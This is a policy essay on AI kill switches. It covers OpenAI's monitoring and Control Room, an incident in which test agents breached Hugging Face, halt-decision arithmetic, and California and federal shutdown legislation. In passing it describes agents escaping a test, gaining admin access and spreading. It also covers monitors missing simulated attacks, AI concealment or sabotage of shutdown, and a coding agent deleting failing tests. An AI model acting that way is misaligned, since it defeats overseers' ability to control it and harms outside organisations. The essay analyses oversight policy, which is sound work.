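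A fast halt therefore depends on the alert. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated monitoring that come before any human response. The first layer uses probes to read the model's internal activity, and later layers use other models to review and investigate. To limit the computing power this takes, the more demanding checks run only when something looks wrong, while the lighter ones run all the time. Even so, OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference being monitored.

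OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the 30-minute rule would have left ample time to prevent the breach. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident closely, and the next incident may look different. Even if the estimate is right, the page could have come two days after the agents reached the internet, since they took a little over three days to get from there into Hugging Face.

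In November 2026 OpenAI shortened the last step, from the decision to stop a model to the halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the inference workloads in its research clusters and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that a job needs permission for each inference request, and the system refuses once someone has marked the job as stopped. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because earlier permissions are stored temporarily. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, all the requests it covers are refused, so the technical default is also to pause.

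Deciding now takes about 50 times as long as noticing, at 30 minutes versus 35 seconds. OpenAI told Axios that its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and its monitors can already pause some jobs instead of alerting staff.

### A simulated National Security Council

A government would face a harder decision than OpenAI's responders, because it would be choosing among responses to several possible enemies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND in which players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. Each run lasted two hours and was designed for ten to 16 players, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organizations.

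In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

The players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would have to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. Mobilizing against China while asking for its help would be very hard, so a wrong guess in the first turn could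 rule out the right response in the second.

The game's designers chose the one-week delay, so the exercise gives no evidence about how long attribution would take. The Hugging Face case suggests that it could realistically take days, even when both companies cooperate and have good logs. The players noted that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information.

The players thought some measures were sensible no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. At least a limited halt could therefore begin before anyone had established who was to blame. But players in all four runs doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown of the vulnerable vehicles, robots and infrastructure, and they did not know how their emergency measures would affect the economy.

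### What a halt would cost

The disruption depends largely on how much has to stop. Pausing one research test delays the researchers waiting for its results. Withdrawing a public model affects the developer's customers and the users of every product built on it, as GitHub's and Notion's users found in June. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organizations need a plan for one.

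The June withdrawal caused relatively little disruption because companies such as Notion could switch to other models. Halting every frontier model would remove the best substitutes at once, so it would probably cause much more disruption than separate withdrawals combined. Programmers could go back to writing code by hand, though more slowly. A company that had replaced its customer service staff with AI agents might have nobody to answer its customers.

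An order to stop all capable models during an AI-driven attack would also take AI tools away from the people trying to contain it. Hugging Face used AI to analyze the attackers' log in hours, work that it says would usually take days.

The person deciding also may not bear all the consequences. A developer that halts its model loses revenue and perhaps customers, while much of the harm from carrying on may fall on outsiders such as Hugging Face. This gives developers a reason to wait too long. An official who will take the blame for a disaster, but not for lost business, may be inclined to order a halt too soon.

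### A rule for deciding

A simple calculation shows how sure someone should be before halting. Suppose that a halt costs C whether or not the danger is real, so that C is also the cost of a false alarm. If the danger is real, the halt avoids a loss of L. The probability that the danger is real is p. Then:

expected loss from carrying on = p × L

cost of halting = C

Halting is cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

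halt when p > C ÷ L

These numbers are all invented. If pausing a research test for a day costs $100,000 and would avoid a $20 million loss, the pause is worthwhile when the probability that the danger is real is at least 0.5 percent. The developer should therefore be willing to pause even if 199 out of 200 such alarms are false. If withdrawing a popular model for a day costs $200 million and would avoid a $2 billion loss, the threshold rises to 10 percent. If halting every frontier model for a day costs $10 billion, it is not worth doing to avoid the same $2 billion loss, even if the danger is certain, but it is worth doing to avoid a $1 trillion loss that has a probability of 1 percent.

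By this reasoning, the staff were probably wrong to let the test continue on June 27, even given what they knew at the time. Stopping it would have had little downside, so letting it continue would have been justified only if they were very confident that it was harmless.

The rule treats the choice as now or never, but responders can usually investigate first. Return to the popular model and suppose that six hours of investigation would settle whether the danger is real. If it is real and the model keeps running, $500 million of the $2 billion loss occurs during those six hours. A six-hour pause costs a quarter as much as a full day's halt, or $50 million. The average cost of each option is then:

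| Option | Danger 8% likely | Danger 12% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | $160 million | $240 million |
| Halt for a full day at once | $200 million | $200 million |
| Keep running while investigating, then halt for a day if the danger is real | $56 million | $84 million |
| Pause while investigating, and extend the halt to a full day if the danger is real | $62 million | $68 million |

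At a probability of 12 percent, the simple rule favors halting for the day over ignoring the alarm, but either form of investigation has a much lower expected loss. If the only choices were a full day's halt and investigating while the model runs, halting would be better only above about 29 percent. The option of getting better evidence nearly triples the simple rule's threshold.

A short pause lowers the threshold again. Pausing is better than leaving the model running during the investigation if the danger is more than about 9 percent likely. If the agents work faster, so that $1.5 billion of the loss would occur within the six hours, the threshold falls to about 3 percent. OpenAI's rule combines the last two options. The activity continues for up to 30 minutes, then pauses if the investigation is still inconclusive.

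This calculation may understate the risk of waiting. Investigations often end without a clear answer, and the model might be harder to stop afterwards, for example because agents have stolen credentials or copied themselves elsewhere. Responders should count the chance of losing control among the risks of waiting.

The rule is harder to apply to the worst cases, because nobody has good data on the probability that a particular alert is the start of a global catastrophe. If the possible loss is enormous, a tiny and unsupported probability is enough to justify almost any halt, and the same argument could justify another one the next day. Frequent false alarms also do harm that is easy to leave out of C, since people learn to ignore them or find ways around the switch. The arithmetic is most useful for narrow halts, where experience with earlier alerts gives some idea of both the costs and the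 odds.

### Should the trigger be automatic?

Speed is the main argument for automatic triggers. Inside Hugging Face, the agents, hundreds of them working in parallel, went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours, from Saturday afternoon into Sunday. Software can act on a warning at night without waking anyone, and without the hesitation an employee might feel about stopping a colleague's experiment. A company that sets the trigger in advance also makes the difficult decision before it has a product launch to protect or an agent trying to talk its staff out of a shutdown.

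But an automatic trigger works only if its detector catches the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, against 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports that half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and only eight were caught in all ten. A trigger connected to that monitoring would often have failed to act, and staff who relied on it might have watched less carefully themselves.

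False positives can also do damage. When Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to run an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines instead. Those safeguards blocked individual requests, but a similar mistake by a trigger that controlled a whole service could cut off every customer. An attacker who knew what activated the trigger could also cause an outage on purpose.

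The threshold calculation suggests making the trigger automatic where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, as when software pauses one research job that can resume from a checkpoint. For a model with millions of users, it may be better for software to block the suspicious accounts or agents immediately and page someone with the authority to withdraw the model. That person would still need a deadline, and there would have to be a default action if they missed it. If the default were to withdraw the model, a false alarm could cut off every customer, while leaving it running would repeat OpenAI's choice of June 27.

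## What has California asked developers to be able to shut down?

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is voluntary, and the company can change it at any time. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom has since come to support much of the idea, and in November 2026 he proposed letting the state order a shutdown itself, but California still has no law that requires the capability or lets the state order its use.

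### The duty in SB 1047

The California Legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, which the developer estimated using average cloud prices. The term also included models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

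Before training such a model, the developer had to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant ending the training and ending the operation of all covered models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The requirement covered only computation, so the developer could have complied without deleting the weights and checkpoints on its disks or locking them away.

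Starting the shutdown duty before training was sensible, because a duty that began at release would not cover unreleased models, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The bill set no time limit for "promptly". It gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, so the drafters presumably left "promptly" vague on purpose. Anthropic took more than four and a half hours to withdraw Fable 5 from its API, and OpenAI says its Control Room can halt a model within 35 seconds of a decision. Both companies could argue that these times are prompt. The bill required developers to consider industry best practices, so the standard might have tightened as companies got faster.

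Even a strict reading of "promptly" would have covered only part of the time to halt, because the word applied to enacting a shutdown, after someone had noticed the problem and decided to act. A separate provision required developers to take reasonable care, before using a model commercially, that people could trace the model's actions back to it. Such a trace would have helped Hugging Face in July 2026, but the duty did not apply to a model used only for training or reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were being tested.

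California would have let each developer decide when to use the switch, but the developer would have had to describe the conditions for a full shutdown in detail in a written safety and security protocol. It would also have had to follow the protocol as written, publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

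This arrangement would have settled some arguments in advance, such as whether agents scanning an internal network justify stopping a test. It also gave developers a reason to write narrow conditions, because they would have had to shut down whenever those conditions were met. A company that promised to shut down only when mass casualties were imminent would have kept nearly all its freedom.

The bill also required a developer shutting down a model to consider, "as appropriate", whether this could disrupt critical infrastructure, defined as systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. The clause did not exempt models that a hospital or a water company relied on, so a developer could still have switched them off. But it could have justified warning such customers first or cutting them off last, and it might also have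 served as an excuse for delay. The clause would have worked better if developers had been required to list these customers before an emergency.

The penalties were modest for companies of this size. The attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. If that compute cost $100 million, the first fine would have been at most $10 million. These fines applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer had no working switch but had caused no harm or imminent threat, the attorney general could ask a court to order it to comply.

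### How the definition narrowed

The definition of a full shutdown changed during the summer of 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, summarizes an earlier version, which the table compares with the final text.

| Provision | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| What a full shutdown ends | Any of the items below | All of the items below |
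| Training | Training of a covered model | The same |
| The model itself | A covered model | A covered model that the developer controls |
| Derivatives | All those the developer controls | The same |
| Duty on cluster operators | Be able to stop resources used to train a covered model | Be able to stop resources used to train or operate models under the customer's control |
| What a court could order | A full shutdown or deletion of the weights, among other things, after harm or an imminent threat | An injunction and any other relief it considered appropriate |

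The most important change was to the line about the model itself. In the June text, only the line about derivatives mentioned control, so someone could read the line about the model as covering every copy in the world. According to the committee's own analysis, however, developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. The final text removed the ambiguity by applying the control condition to both lines.

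Another doubt remained because the bill never defined "controlled". A developer whose contract lets it withdraw its model from Amazon Bedrock arguably controls the copies there, but it would need Amazon to carry out the shutdown. The duty would probably not have covered copies of Claude on classified military networks, which Anthropic says it cannot reach. The bill's requirements also would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

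The definition of a derivative had a stranger gap. Under the final text, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded cheaper fine-tuning, which is the usual kind and can be enough to remove a model's safeguards. The gap looks like a drafting mistake, and a court could have closed it by treating the copy as a covered model in its own right, since it was also a product of the original training.

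### Did the bill threaten open-weight models?

Opponents said the shutdown duty would cripple open-weight AI. In August 2024 the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if somebody might later delete it. The worry is reasonable in itself, because a startup would be taking a serious risk if its main product depended on a file that another company could disable.

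Under the bill's final text, a developer did not need to be able to shut down a copy on a stranger's computer, because that copy was not under the developer's control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already written in June that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The bill also did not cover that summer's leading open-weight model, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, because Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it, well under the bill's threshold.

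Other provisions were a greater concern for open-weight developers. A developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Its testing had to account for what people might do to the model afterwards, including removing its safeguards. This rule would have weighed more heavily on open releases, because a company that publishes its weights has to judge the risk correctly beforehand, while one that keeps them private can watch for misuse and withdraw access.

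The concession on control would also have let a developer comply fully while stopping very few of a model's running copies. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an open-weight model on its own servers and other people run 9,000. The company could comply with the bill by stopping its own copies in a minute, but the other 90 percent would keep running. Lawmakers could hardly have demanded more, since a developer cannot recall weights that the public has already downloaded. The bill could therefore have made much difference to an open-weight model only before the developer released it.

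### The separate duty on computing clusters

SB 1047 also set requirements for whoever operated the computers. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the resources the customer was using to train or operate models. The operator also had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model, and keep the records for seven years.

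The operators' duty widened over the summer, while the developers' duty narrowed. The June version applied only to training covered models, but the final text added inference and dropped the limit to covered models. The operators' shutdown capability could have served as a backup if a developer had lost control of its own systems or refused to act. As with developers, the bill required operators to have the capability but did not say when they should use it.

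The definition of a cluster was demanding. The machines needed a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second and fast links between them. A single Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so a cluster would have needed about:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

Nvidia advertises up to four times that speed for less precise arithmetic, which would lower the threshold to about 25,000 chips. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, too few to meet either threshold. A customer could also have split its work among several clusters, each too small for the duty to apply. The fines for operators started at $50,000, a trivial sum for a company that owns 100,000 AI chips.

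### The veto and the 10^26 line

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill picked out models by their size and cost. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do, in a passage quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

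None of this was an argument against shutdown switches as such, and the complaint about small models could equally have led to a broader bill. Events have since supported that complaint. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 1047's original definition would have missed those models, even the ones that advanced the frontier, so Anthropic would have needed a shutdown switch only for its larger models.

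Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. A developer with better methods can train a stronger model with the same number of operations, so a fixed compute threshold covers fewer of the models that matter each year. Outsiders also have trouble telling which models exceed the threshold. According to Kaplan, public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have usually been too high.

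Mistral Large 4 falls far below SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold. Mistral trained it on 3,800 chips for about two months, or roughly 5.5 million chip-hours. Each chip-hour would have had to cost about $18 to reach $100 million, and cloud companies usually charge a few dollars. So SB 1047 would not have applied to this trillion-weight model, which anyone can now download. Even if it had, California would have had difficulty enforcing the law against a Paris company.

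The bill's authors had expected the number of operations to go out of date. From 2027 a state agency would have set a new figure each year, but it could not have changed the $100 million condition, which also rose with inflation. This matters because computing gets cheaper. Suppose that a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. The cost of reaching the limit is then:

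operations per chip-hour = 4 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18

chip-hours needed = 10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million

cost ≈ 69 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

At these assumed prices, a training run of 10^26 operations meets both conditions. If better chips halve the cost of each operation, the same run costs about $69 million and the bill no longer applies to it. A run would then need about 1.44 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million. The agency could lower the operations threshold, but this would not bring in any more models, because they would still cost less than $100 million.

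Compute thresholds do have the advantage that developers can apply them before training, when SB 1047 required the switch to be in place. At that point a developer knew roughly how much computing it planned to buy, but nobody knew how capable the model would be. The threshold also kept small companies out of the law's reach. But it might make more sense to apply a shutdown duty to the company than to the model, because a large developer typically runs all its models through the same control plane. Once it has a working switch for one model, including the rest should take little extra work.

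### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group that Li, who had criticized the shutdown duty, helped lead. The group published its conclusions as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The legislature then took up SB 53, a narrower bill that mainly required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a weaker form of the shutdown duty, which would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control during a critical incident. The committee stressed that developers would not have to maintain that ability. A company could legally have answered "no", though it would have had to explain that answer to customers, insurers and journalists.

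Even this was left out of SB 53, the law that Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it does not specifically require them to say whether they can shut a model down. A developer can choose whether to mention a shutdown procedure in its published framework.

SB 53 also kept the 10^26 threshold for deciding which models count as frontier models, but dropped the cost condition for each model. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore a problem for a law now in force as well as for a bill that never became law. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) partly anticipates this problem, with a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation. But it does not anticipate that a leading company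 would advance the frontier with models below the threshold.

The law contributes to a fast halt mainly through incident reporting, but the reporting deadlines are long. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A government that learns of an incident after two weeks will usually be too late to help stop it.

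### The order and recommendations of 2026

The Hugging Face incident and other attacks by AI agents renewed interest in a shutdown requirement. On September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. Among other things, the agency had to examine whether it was feasible to require a "kill switch" for frontier models, and whether an independent organization could keep verifying that it worked. This revived part of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

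The order did not itself require any company to build a switch. It also depends on inspectors who are not yet in place, since the agency has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for organizations applying to do this work. Ongoing verification would still improve on SB 1047, which called for an annual audit but did not specify a test of the switch.

The recommendations followed on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that the plan describes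 several layers of intervention rather than a single on-off switch.

The state's power would be a last resort. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) explains that it would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. Neither of the year's best-documented cases involved such a refusal. Anthropic obeyed the federal directive in June. OpenAI never refused to stop its agents in July, but it noticed too late what they were doing. Until then, an official with the power to order the company to stop them would not have known there was a reason to do so.

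Faster reporting might help more with that kind of failure. The recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting most critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and keep the 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made the connection on July 20. If the reporting period had started then, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 4 and the 48-hour deadline on July 22, a day before OpenAI's staff reported that all workloads of the research model's family had been shut down. The state could then at least have asked whether anything was still running. But a developer could lawfully wait the full 48 hours, so these deadlines would not ensure a halt within hours.

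Some objections concern the auditors who would check the switch. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation group METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. An auditor under this pressure might accept a staged demonstration. To address this, the recommendations propose that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.

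*California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026), an October opinion piece in the Santa Monica Daily Press, also objects that California will need more than a switch to keep AI under control. The November plan largely reflects this view, adding safety standards and independent testing throughout a model's development. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised on the plan, defended this wider oversight in Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), saying that the cafeteria at an AI company gets more oversight than its models do.

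Parag Amin, a lawyer, compared the switch to the fire extinguishers that businesses must keep. The comparison suits the requirement that developers have a working shutdown procedure, which is little burden until they use it. It suits the state's power less well, because an official could order a shutdown when the company believes there is no emergency. Anthropic thought the findings behind the June directive did not show an emergency. If officials could act only after a company refused, companies would have some protection against hasty orders, but they could also delay by saying that they were still investigating or had already done enough. For the power to work within hours, the law would have to set a deadline for companies to respond and say whether they must obey while they appeal.

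California is well placed to enforce a shutdown order. According to the executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in the state. A developer in San Francisco can stop a model on its servers in Texas, so the location of the servers matters less than whether the company is subject to California law. The state would have much less power over companies based elsewhere. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt the plan nationally or treat it as a minimum, and a federal AI Kill Switch Act is before Congress.

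The next steps are up to the legislature, whose members can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

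## What could national governments order?

U.S. federal law includes no power designed for stopping an AI model in an emergency, so in June 2026 the government used an export rule against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Six weeks later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 to create such a power. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Lieu's office presented the bill as an answer to the June directive and to the attack on Hugging Face. Read literally, the bill might not have allowed a shutdown order in either case.

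### Which companies the bill would reach

The bill would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices, the same figure SB 1047 used. At the prices assumed in the SB 1047 example, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so the bill might miss some of the Claude models that Anthropic trained in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. But "development" could include experiments and the generation of training data, which would bring more models under the bill.

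The federal threshold would be easier to correct than California's. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and then every year, taking into account what the systems can do. California's agency could have changed the number of operations but not the $100 million threshold.

A covered company would have to meet three conditions:

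- It operates a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It makes the system available to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

A laboratory that built a powerful model and used it only for its own research would therefore have no duties under the bill, however dangerous the model was. OpenAI would presumably be covered because it sells models, but it could argue that its duties don't extend to unreleased ones, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

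The revenue condition has a similar problem. If it applies to each model separately, every new model would be exempt until at least the following January. Fable 5, for example, had been on sale for three days when the June directive arrived, and it had earned nothing in 2025. Regulators would probably add up a company's revenue from all its covered models, but the wording is ambiguous.

A cloud company that hosts covered models and earns enough from them, as Amazon might through Bedrock, seems to meet the conditions even if it didn't develop the models. A company that only rents out machines or data center space probably doesn't, because it doesn't operate the models.

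Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI agent that would be hard to stop under the bill. A mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a closed frontier model, fine-tunes them for commercial cyber operations and runs the agent in rented data center space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospital systems, while sending the firm false logs. The firm is probably too small to meet the bill's revenue condition. The developer may well meet it, but the license gives the developer no control over the agent, so an order to the developer would not stop the agent.

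### What companies would have to be able to do

Homeland Security would act through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, which would have 90 days to issue a rule requiring covered companies to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access to it, shut the system down, and suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk. Anthropic showed in June that it could cut off users' access, and OpenAI's Control Room can stop inference in the company's research clusters.

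The bill's list does not include training, which SB 1047 named explicitly. Regulators might still interpret "shut down" to include training, because the bill does not define the term. But a new training run might not count as a covered system until it has used $100 million of computing. The duty to be able to stop inference could at least apply to the model copies that attempt tasks during reinforcement learning, but an ordinary training run on text could continue.

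The bill also lacks the limit California eventually added, which applied the shutdown requirement only to copies the developer controlled. A company that sells access to a model and also publishes its weights might be unable to meet the federal duty. Regulators could address this by rule, since they would have to consider how companies make weights available when updating the definitions.

CISA would have to consider requiring milder measures as well. These include slowing a model's output, giving it fewer chips, disabling one of its abilities, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

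Milder measures would make it easier to act on weak evidence. If disabling a model's internet access is a tenth as disruptive as shutting it down and prevents the same harm, it is worth doing when that harm is a tenth as likely. However, CISA would have to consider these measures but could decide not to require them.

### When the government could give an order

Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

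- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by a system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights

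*AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) described this as a power over models that put human life or the economy at risk. The definitions are broader in one way, because only the deaths-or-damage category requires any harm. That would let officials act early but also give them a great deal of discretion. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its program appear to work is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and that kind of cheating is fairly common. The main protection for companies is that the ordered action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

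The power is also narrower than Rozen describes, because it applies only after an incident has occurred. A test showing that a model could disable a power grid would not be enough, nor would intelligence that criminals were about to misuse the model.

The bill also would not treat anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" as a covered incident. There is a good reason for this exclusion, since testers provoke bad behavior on purpose and companies might test less if every success counted as an incident. But Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal evaluation. Ted Lieu's office published an article reporting that Anthropic and Meta models had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests. The exclusion could therefore have kept all three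 cases from counting as covered incidents.

The government could reasonably argue that the exclusion did not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and OpenAI's agents had left theirs when they reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion still applied. A better exclusion would cover only events whose effects stay inside the test environment. The German broadcaster DW found a similar gap in an existing voluntary US commitment on models before release, which would not stop a model still in testing.

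The June directive fits the definitions even less well. Nobody had died, and nobody had reported that Fable 5 concealed anything or resisted a shutdown. It had found software vulnerabilities because Amazon's researchers asked it to. The bill would require Anthropic to be able to suspend accounts that broke the law or Anthropic's terms of service, but the Secretary would have struggled to find a covered incident that justified withdrawing the model from everyone.

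### How quickly an order would take effect

The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order through CISA's director, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. No judge would have to approve it first. The time limits in the bill are these:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The company reports an incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| The Secretary consults and decides | None |
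| The company carries out the shutdown | None, unless the order sets one |
| The company preserves the weights and logs, notifies users and confirms compliance | "As soon as practicable" |
| CISA verifies compliance | None |
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| The Secretary answers | 5 days, after which silence counts as refusal |
| The company asks the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | 60 days after the order |

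The phrase "as soon as practicable" applies directly only to preserving, notifying and confirming. But a company cannot confirm a shutdown until it has finished it, so the phrase creates some pressure to shut down quickly. The Secretary could presumably also set a one-hour deadline in the order.

Preserving the weights lets investigators study what went wrong, but the bill would not require the company to lock them away in the meantime.

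CISA would have to verify the shutdown through an audit, the system's logs, an inspection or some other forensic review. That would be an improvement on June, when Anthropic's status page announced the suspension too early. But if CISA took a week to check, the government would not know during the emergency whether its order had worked.

The 15-day reporting deadline matches the one in California's SB 53. In the Hugging Face case, it would have expired after OpenAI had shut down the last checkpoint on its own.

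A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, so a company that used its full 48 hours could wait a week for an answer with its model switched off. This seems right for an emergency power, since otherwise any company could keep a model running by requesting reconsideration. The more serious problem is that an order would have no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it. If orders lapsed after a week unless a judge renewed them, the government could act just as quickly and a mistaken order would do less damage.

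### Penalties for refusing

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. Homeland Security would first have to give the company notice and the chance of a hearing, so the fines would serve as a threat rather than a way to stop a model within hours.

The strength of the threat depends on the company's revenue. A company that earned $500 million a year from its models would take in about $1.4 million a day, and a $20 million daily fine would soon ruin it. One that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day, and could afford to pay the fine while it argued in court. The Attorney General could also sue for "appropriate relief". A court injunction might matter more to the larger company than the fine, because defying it would be contempt of court.

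Another clause weakens the duty to have a working switch. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. This is reasonable for a fault that engineers find in a routine check, but it could also excuse the failure of a switch that nobody had tried before the emergency, and the bill does not require companies to practice.

### Objections to giving the government this power

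Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it is dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 names the officials but is vaguer about what would stop. An order could cover one account or an entire system, and the wording leaves unclear whether a system includes its older versions, customized copies and the products built on it. Because the bill defines loss of control broadly, the Secretary would mostly decide when an order is justified.

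The sponsors argue that officials will intervene anyway and should do so under a law written for the purpose. Lieu's office called the use of export law in June awkward, and Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process". The comparison with June partly supports this argument. The export directive to Anthropic included no details of the security concern, whereas H.R. 9917 would require a report to Congress and allow a court challenge, though only after the order had been issued.

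Ibrahim (2026), in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, considers the power sweeping and expects it to seriously harm competition and security. Political misuse is easy to imagine, because in 2026 the government was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply chain label. An official who wanted to punish a company could probably find conduct that met the definition of loss of control. The proportionality requirement would help the company in court, but its customers might have moved to a competitor by then.

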